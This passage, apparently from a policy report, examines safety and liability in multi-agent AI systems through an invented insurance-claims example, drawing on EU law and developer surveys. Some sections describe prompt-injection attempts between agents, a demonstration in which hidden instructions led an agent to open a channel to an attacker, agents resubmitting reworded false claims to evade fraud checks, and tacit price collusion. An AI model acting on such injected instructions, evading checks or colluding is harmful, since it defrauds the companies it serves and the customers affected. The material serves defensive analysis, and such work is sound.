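| See | Every message, instruction and tool call | Messages between the two companies, and any records the firm has agreed to share | Only what the agent sends |
| Test | The whole system | The real agents together, if the agreement provides for it; otherwise a stand-in | Its own defences, with testers playing a hostile agent |
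| Stop | Any agent | Its own side, and the firm's agent if the platform will suspend it | Only its own side |
| Investigate | One complete log | Two logs that staff have to join | Half of the exchange, plus the customer's account |

The insurer can't copy the repair firm's agent into its sandbox. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against plausible stand-ins, such as other copies of the company's own agent. But two copies of the orchestrator would probably understand "made safe" in the same way, so the test would pass. Joint tests of both companies' real agents in a shared environment are more likely to reveal the problem.

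The insurer can stop its own messages and payments, but it can't cancel materials that the repair firm has already ordered. It needs the firm's cooperation, a contract or a court to do that, and all of these are much slower than the agents.

An investigator would find that the firm's log records "made safe" as sent and the insurer's log records it as received, with no obvious transmission error in either. To find the cause, someone would have to compare what the two companies mean by the phrase.

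### Safeguards that need other organisations

Reid and colleagues divide shared rules into an agreement, which binds the companies, and the technical infrastructure their agents use. The insurer can't create either on its own.

| Safeguard | What it does | Who can put it in place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Links each agent to a company that answers for it | The platform, which checks companies when they join | It covers only agents on the platform. |
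| Message standards | Give each status and unit one written meaning | The companies agree the meanings, and the platform rejects messages in the wrong form | Software can check the form of a message but not how an agent understands it. |
| Contracts | Settle who pays, who may cancel and how to resolve disputes | The companies, or the platform through its terms | They work at human speed. |
| Joint logs | Let investigators follow a job from one company to the next | Each company signs its own records, and the platform joins them | A signature proves who vouched for an entry, not that the entry is true. |
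| Reputation | Shows how an agent has behaved with others | The platform | One party can invent many identities that praise each other. |
| Platform limits | Slow down or pause all the agents together | The platform, or a regulator that requires it to | A badly chosen limit blocks honest work. |

For the burst pipe, the cheapest safeguard is to define "made safe" in writing as meaning that the water must stay off. The companies could also require both agents to confirm the terms before either acts. The orchestrator would send back "repair finished, customer may use water", and the repair firm's software would reject it.

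Shared identity already exists in some payment systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Reputation systems are less mature, and they depend on identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. A reputation system that counted each agent's recommendation separately would be easy to manipulate.

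The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, sets out a broader programme that draws on a workshop with the Brookings Institution. Its title promises foundational principles and thresholds, and it names five areas for action:

- *Identify*: standard identifiers for agents, and registries of models.
- *Evaluate*: tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
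- *Monitor*: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- *Report*: ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- *Incentivise*: liability, insurance and procurement rules that reward responsible behaviour.

These areas of work don't give an engineer limits to test against. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* announced a follow-up seminar on which actors are best placed to carry out each action. The insurer can start on procurement by sending jobs only to repair firms that accept joint tests and keep signed logs.

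### Delegating through a chain of companies

The repair firm may pass the job on to a plumbing company that the insurer has no contract with. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind researchers, proposes rules for such chains. An agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. Otherwise, it should divide the task until each part is verifiable. "Fix the kitchen" is too vague, but "replace the pipe and show that it holds pressure for 30 minutes" would qualify. The parties also agree in advance on progress reports, access to data and compensation for cancellation.

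When the plumber finishes, the repair firm's agent checks the work and sends the insurer a signed report. The insurer checks the report and whether the repair firm is competent to inspect plumbing. Liability follows the contracts, so if the pipe leaks, the insurer claims from the repair firm, which claims from the plumber. The repair firm can't avoid the insurer's claim by blaming the plumber.

In a long chain, the person who gave the original instruction can't check everyone further down. The proposed framework therefore includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice, that liability falls on the company behind the agent. The insurer could place a firebreak at the repair firm by letting it subcontract only if it accepts liability for the result.

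The paper proposes the framework but doesn't test it in an experiment. The framework's signed reports can also cover faulty work. Suppose plumbers do 5% of jobs badly and the repair firm catches four out of five of those. The insurer still receives validly signed reports for the remaining faulty jobs, which make up 1% of the total. The insurer should therefore inspect some repairs itself.

The framework would also require whoever does the work to deposit money beforehand, which they would lose if a panel ruled against them. That gives the plumber a reason to be careful, but a small business may not have the cash.

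### A claimant's unknown agent

Reid and colleagues describe two approaches a company can take when there are no shared rules. It can restrict its agents so tightly that a hostile agent gains little by deceiving them, or it can give them more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are still largely immature. Claims handling suits the restrictive approach.

Every claim names a policy, and the insurer knows who bought it, an advantage many companies lack. If the insurer can reach the customer, it doesn't need to know who built the agent. Before deciding a claim, it can send the main facts to the customer's phone number on file and ask her to confirm them. This would catch an agent that claimed for a television that doesn't exist, but not a customer who lies.

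Agents can also retry far more often than people. Suppose the fraud-check agent misses 5% of false claims, and a claimant's agent rewords and resubmits a false claim after each refusal. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Sending the claim to a person after two attempts reduces the agent's chance of getting past the software to about 10%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and an agent that learns from the reasons for each refusal might succeed more often. The insurer still has to give reasons, because honest customers need them.

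Text from unknown agents can contain attacks. In 72 hours on Moltbook, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents. A claimant's agent might also send a link and ask to continue the conversation elsewhere. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat channel to the attacker. The insurer's agents should treat any such link as text and connect only to services on an approved list.

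Persuasion is also a risk. Reid and colleagues cite research in which adding one persuasive hostile agent to a group discussion lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This is another reason to give the assessment agent only the facts of a claim.

A test may reveal that an unknown agent can cause harm, but it can't prove to the insurer that the agent is harmless, because an agent that behaves well in a test may still be able to cause harm. Testers can only play the part of hostile agents and check whether the insurer's defences hold.

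Banning agents would not solve the problem, because the insurer has no reliable way to detect one that doesn't identify itself. A ban would also exclude customers who need an agent's help because of a disability or poor English. If the insurer blocks an agent, the customer must still be able to claim by phone.

### Fuel prices and the Flash Crash

Harm can arise even when every company's software does what its owner wants. For example, the repair firms' agents might each learn that cutting a quote only makes their rivals cut theirs, and so stop cutting quotes. Quotes would rise without any agreement, and each one would look reasonable to the insurer. Hammond and colleagues would class this as collusion.

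Germany's fuel stations provide evidence that this can happen in a real market. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. A station with a margin of 8 cents a litre would then earn about 11 cents. Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Margins in these markets rose only where all the competitors appeared to have adopted it, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

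Those programs were not language models, but language-model agents have also settled on high prices in simulations. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real markets. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies still rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Walmart's negotiating agents, for example, dealt with human suppliers.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value, and algorithmic trading was one suspected contributor. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) examined transaction records from a stock-index futures market where a large automated selling program was running. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Programs can therefore take part in a crash while behaving normally, and testing them on an ordinary day wouldn't reveal the danger.

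Applying this to today's agents requires a further inference. Reid and colleagues imagine customers' agents that all switch to whichever insurer has just cut its price. The insurer raises its price in response, the agents move to the next one, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has measured this among language-model agents at scale. The proposed safeguards are compulsory delays and automatic pauses, which come from experience with financial markets. Only someone who can see and control the whole market can apply them, so on the repair platform the operator has to do it.

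### Who pays for a flooded kitchen

The EU AI Act already divides some of the responsibility for high-risk systems among the organisations involved. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes over the provider's duties. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the system's instructions for use and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

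These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules and probably won't cover household claims either. They also apply only within a supply chain. The repair firm's agent exchanges messages with the insurer's system, but the firm doesn't supply it to the insurer as a component, so Article 25 would do little about a misunderstanding between the two systems.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has a much wider reach. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the insurer can be liable for its own agents. Suppose the insurer puts its agents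 into service in January 2027, and the repair firm buys its agent from a software supplier.

The Directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of personal data files. Damage to the customer's floor and furniture qualifies. A wrongly refused claim would not, because according to the recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, purely economic loss doesn't trigger liability. The customer would have to rely on her insurance contract or other national law instead.

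A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. The insurer connected its system to repair firms' agents, so it could have foreseen that they might use trade terms differently. The case against the supplier is weaker, because its agent used the term as the repair firm intended. The insurer might argue that the harm came from a wrong message, which is information and therefore not a product under the recitals. The customer could reply that the defect was in the software that sent the message.

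**Evidence.** The customer first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with the message about the water and photographs of the damage. The court can then order the insurer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the insurer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the customer shows that it is likely. The insurer can try to rebut either presumption.

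A company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so the customer may need logs from both companies. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, and her right generally expires after ten years. An insurer that deletes its logs after six months may therefore be unable to defend itself.

**Several liable parties.** If the court holds both the insurer and the software supplier liable, the customer can recover the full €6,000 from either. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A contract between them can divide the cost but can't reduce what she receives. A mistake by someone else, such as the plumber, doesn't reduce it either. Her own fault might, for example if she had ignored a note from the plumber telling her not to open the tap.

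Using the agent doesn't make the repair firm a manufacturer, so a claim against it would need another legal basis, such as negligence. The same is true of the platform, unless its own software was defective. The Directive doesn't make a platform liable just for failing to notice a pattern among other companies' agents.

### Should developers or platforms answer for interactions?

The case for holding each developer responsible rests on its control over which outside agents its system accepts, what they can influence and whether to connect at all. The insurer could have asked the repair firm what "made safe" meant before sending a safety message to a customer. If developers could leave such problems to a platform, they would have less reason to look for them. An injured person also needs someone to claim against without waiting for new institutions. The Directive's test of foreseeable effects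 from connected products fits this view well.

Some problems need platforms or regulators because a single developer can't see or fix them. A repair firm that examines only its own agent would find nothing wrong with its quotes, and it profits from the higher prices. A firm that held its quotes down would give up the extra profit while its rivals kept theirs. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about shared resources, where companies that show restraint lose out to those that don't. Only a common rule can remove that disadvantage, and enforcing it requires an operator that can see the whole market.

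Kolt (2026) makes a legal argument for new technical and legal infrastructure. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement are the usual ways to control someone who acts for another, but they might not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares such infrastructure with that of shipping, where vessels broadcast their identity and position, and proposes agent identifiers, model registries and central incident reporting.

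The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* takes the middle position that developers should train each system to cooperate without colluding or deceiving, but that the wider environment also needs action. It is hard to decide who should handle which failure. A reasonable test is who could have noticed the problem and stopped it. By that test, the insurer should answer for the burst pipe case, and the platform for rising quotes across a hundred firms. Regulators should require the platform to look for such rises, because a platform that earns commission on each repair also gains from higher prices.

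This test has no clear result for agents that meet on the open internet, where no operator sees all of them. No widely trusted body issues identities to such agents, and Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards organisation with government funding may be best placed to establish one. No such organisation had done so by August 2026.

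## What developers do and disclose today

Methods exist for testing, monitoring and investigating groups of agents, though all have weaknesses. Outsiders can learn whether developers use these methods only from what companies publish and what their staff tell researchers. Both sources contain much more information about agents in general than about multi-agent systems.

### What companies publish

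Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept those that met three sets of criteria. The agent had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, choose its own tools and make changes outside the chat window. The agent or its developer had to be prominent, for instance through 10,000 online searches or a company value of at least $1 billion. Finally, the public had to be able to use the agent for general tasks without programming skills. A claims system like the invented insurer's would not qualify, because it is specialised and internal.

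Seven researchers used public documents, websites and demonstrations to fill in 45 fields for each agent, including eight on safety. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The researchers did not test the agents.

The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model or product. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index's *Further Details* adds that 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some developers may have tested only the underlying model.

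Information on monitoring and stopping agents was more common. Ten agents gave users a detailed record of their actions, while 12 had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a usage limit. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 agents. Four others could run autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms could only stop all their agents at once.

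These counts don't prove that the missing work never happened, because a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same in the Index as one that doesn't test. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" when they could confirm that something didn't exist. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 had no information. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four agents.

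Developers' silence about their safety tests still matters to customers, because an insurer can't use a test it has never seen as evidence in its safety case. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the previous edition of the index, had already found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety.

Disclosing safety information doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet Claude models were among those that took unintended actions on real websites in 2026.

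### Tests of several agents together

The Index assesses each product separately and doesn't report how many developers test several agents together. The system cards it describes also focus on individual agents. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, none of which requires a second agent, covered compliance with its usage policies, resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, false statements, fairness, dangerous weapons knowledge, hacking ability and autonomy.

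Anthropic measured how well its team of research agents performed, and Google DeepMind watched a false proof technique spread among 100 agents in a research experiment. Neither study shows whether a laboratory tests the safety of its multi-agent products before release.

Platforms that host other companies' agents leave much of this work to their customers. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, from October 2026, draws on work with customers that have deployed multi-agent systems in several countries. Microsoft's platform gives each agent its own identity, runs sessions in isolation, keeps fixed versions and records traces by default when used with Microsoft's software libraries. The customer remains responsible for permissions, effects on the business and evidence that the whole system behaves correctly.

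Microsoft recommends a release check for each of its design and security practices. In the second part of the series, it describes release work as proving that users in every region reach the exact version that the customer tested. The advice is sound, but it isn't evidence of how many customers follow it. Several of the platform's controls, including points where software can intervene in an agent's tool calls, were still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production systems.

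### What developers report in interviews and surveys

Interviews can reveal practices that companies don't publish. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams under a promise of anonymity and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in use or in a pilot. The researchers collected the data between April and November 2025.

Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions in use. In the survey, 74% of those who answered the question used people to check their agents' work, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. These methods are reasonable, but without a fixed set of tasks, a team can't easily tell whether a new model has made the system worse. One team kept old models running because newer ones broke its agents' workflows.

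The teams did control their agents in other ways. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows whose steps people had set in advance, and 68% of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents could only read data, and others had to pass checks in a sandbox before their changes took effect. Pan and colleagues recruited participants mostly through their own professional networks, so their percentages may not apply to the whole industry.

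More recent evidence suggests that companies are becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents let the agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. That is a surprisingly large fall for one month, and differences between the two groups of respondents may explain part of it.

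### How common connected agents are

The lack of multi-agent tests matters less if few companies connect their agents. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and agent start-ups, and their report names ten of them. From these consultations, they found that companies with several agents rarely connect them on purpose. Agents were connected mainly in coding, where one agent starts others to work on parts of a task, and by chance through shared documents and calendars.

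Some customer-facing systems had several agents, but often only one was active at a time. A routing agent passed the customer's question to a specialist agent, along with the full original context. This left little room for the misunderstandings and lost information that affect longer chains of agents.

Other sources describe a much faster change. Cognizant's *Enterprise AI* (2026) cites a study by the company and HFS Research in which 73% of the companies surveyed already ran multi-agent systems. It also reports that 21% of enterprises had experienced cascading failures when one agent malfunctioned. Cognizant is an IT services company that argues businesses need new infrastructure for their agents, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration* (Trent, 2026) cites data from more than 20,000 customers of the software company Databricks, showing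 that multi-agent workflows grew by 327% in four months. That is more than a fourfold increase, but the percentage doesn't show how many workflows there were at the start.

The sources probably disagree partly because they define multi-agent systems differently. In TechTarget's *Agentic AI in practice*, the consultant Martin Bufi describes real deployments as typically multi-agent, but he includes agents that work one after another. Reid and colleagues also saw such systems, but distinguished them from agents that exchange messages back and forth. Connected agents are probably becoming more common, but ten consultations are too few to show how rare they were, and the surveys don't show how closely the agents interact.

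### Gaps in the frameworks

Developers who follow published frameworks may still miss hazards that arise between agents. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security and risk frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats in nine categories. To compile the list of threats, they wrote a detailed technical description of multi-agent systems, then used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats and explain how each differed from the risks of a single model. A certified specialist carried out the first review.

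The threats include two agents that each stay within their permissions but together leak customer data by email, and an approval request that is granted automatically if no reviewer responds in time.

The researchers expected an average score of at least 2. The weakest category was non-determinism, where agents behave differently under the same conditions, with an average of 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. Data leakage was second weakest, at 1.340. The Agentic Security Initiative from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. It also led on design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office led on development and operation. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework.

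The rankings are less certain than the decimals suggest. Nguyen and colleagues state that no framework covers most of any category, but a framework can't cover 65.3% of all threats unless it covers at least that share of one category. The percentage may instead be a share of the maximum score, which would include credit for partial coverage. AI also proposed the threats, and a long list can contain many variations on one problem. A general framework could score badly because it doesn't name a specific attack, even if its advice would prevent that attack. The study is most useful for finding topics that a framework omits, and it can't measure the safety of companies that use the framework.

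### Practice against each duty

The table compares the duties with what developers document. Figures out of 30 come from Staufer and colleagues, and figures out of 20 from Pan and colleagues.

| Duty | What guidance asks | What developers document | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find hazards | Look for failures that arise between agents. | Some companies report cascading failures, but there are no figures on how many looked for hazards first. | Very weak |
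| Limit authority | Give each agent only the access its task needs. | 8 of 30 agents have documented limits on tools and permissions, and 9 of 30 run in isolation. | Moderate for single agents, weak for delegation |
| Test before release | Test the agents together, even if each passed alone. | 4 of 30 agents have their own system card, and 15 of 20 teams had no benchmark. | Moderate for single agents, very weak for groups |
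| Monitor | Watch for changes in behaviour and respond to alerts. | 12 of 30 agents have no usage monitoring or only notices about usage limits. | Moderate, but from public documents only |
| Keep people in control | Have people decide at set points, according to the risk. | 68% of surveyed systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. | Moderate on how often people intervene, weak on what they catch |
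| Stop the system | Let people pause, stop and reverse agents. | 20 of 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop. | Moderate that controls exist, weak that they work |
| Investigate failures | Keep records from which people can reconstruct events. | 10 of 30 agents show detailed records of their actions. | Weak, because a record may not reveal the cause |
| Align with human values | Identify the people affected and test requirements based on their values. | OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for fairness. Business platforms mainly document legal compliance and data security. | Very weak |
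| Deal with outside agents | Make it possible to identify an agent and who answers for it. | 7 of 30 agents have published, stable identifiers, and 1 of 30 signs its requests to websites. | Moderate on identity, very weak on joint tests |

The evidence is strongest for features that outsiders can see, such as a stop button. It is weakest for companies' internal work, such as hazard analysis, and for anything that involves several agents.

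### Why practice falls short

Good tests can be expensive because experts have to supply the correct answers. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data. If the insurer wanted 3,000 test claims and an assessor needed ten minutes for each, the answers would take 500 hours. At €60 an hour, that is €30,000, which is affordable for a company that handles 1,000 claims a day but not for a small start-up. Some answers also arrive late. One team's insurance agents received feedback only through later financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. These costs are a good explanation for missing tests, but they don't adequately explain why developers fail to document how to stop an agent.

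Of the 30 agents in the Index, 24 launched or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for long trials. But Cognizant reports that only 24% of companies moved from a trial version to real use in under three months, so most had time for at least some system-level tests.

Developers can choose from 16 frameworks for guidance, but they have no common test for groups of agents and no agreed pass mark. This makes it difficult to publish results that customers can compare, though a company can still publish its own method and results. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on ability tests, often without comparable safety results.

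Companies may keep test results private to protect their methods or to avoid helping attackers. Secrecy could explain much of what is missing from the Index, but it doesn't explain the interview findings. Teams that spoke anonymously had less reason to hide their tests, and most still had no benchmark. Part of the gap is therefore in the testing itself, not just in what companies publish.

**Unclear responsibility.** Staufer and colleagues describe an agent on HubSpot's business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. Responsibility is even harder to divide when there are several agents, because the complete system may exist only at the customer. Microsoft, for example, can publish tests of its platform but not of an insurer's particular combination of agents, and the insurer, which can test that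 combination, has little reason to publish the results.

Of the five explanations, unclear responsibility best explains why system-level tests are so rare in public documents. Cost and the lack of standards are probably bigger reasons why some companies don't run them at all. A buyer could address part of the problem with a contract that requires the supplier to share its test results and help test the complete system.

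### Are present systems simple enough for ordinary software practice?

A developer could reply that most of these duties are excessive for the systems companies actually run. Findings by Pan and colleagues and by Reid and colleagues suggest that in many current systems, people set the order of the steps, only one agent is active at a time and a person checks the result. Such systems are close to ordinary business software, and engineers already know how to restrict access, test connections between programs, keep logs and restore an earlier version.

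The amount of testing should depend on the system. A company that uses one agent to sort customer questions and another to answer them doesn't need to test hundreds of pairs of agents. It can spend the time checking whether the answers are right.

But ordinary software practice also includes a way to stop a program and a fixed set of tests to repeat after each change. Many developers don't document how to stop their systems or don't have such tests. A simple arrangement of agents can also produce complicated behaviour, as Bajaj and colleagues showed in a loan experiment with four agents in a line.

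The reply also stops applying once agents share memory or money, or start other agents. The invented insurer's system does all of these. If the system handled one claim at a time and used a program instead of agents for payments, the insurer could drop the tests in which payment agents compete for the reserve, but it would still have to find out whether its agents refuse honest customers.
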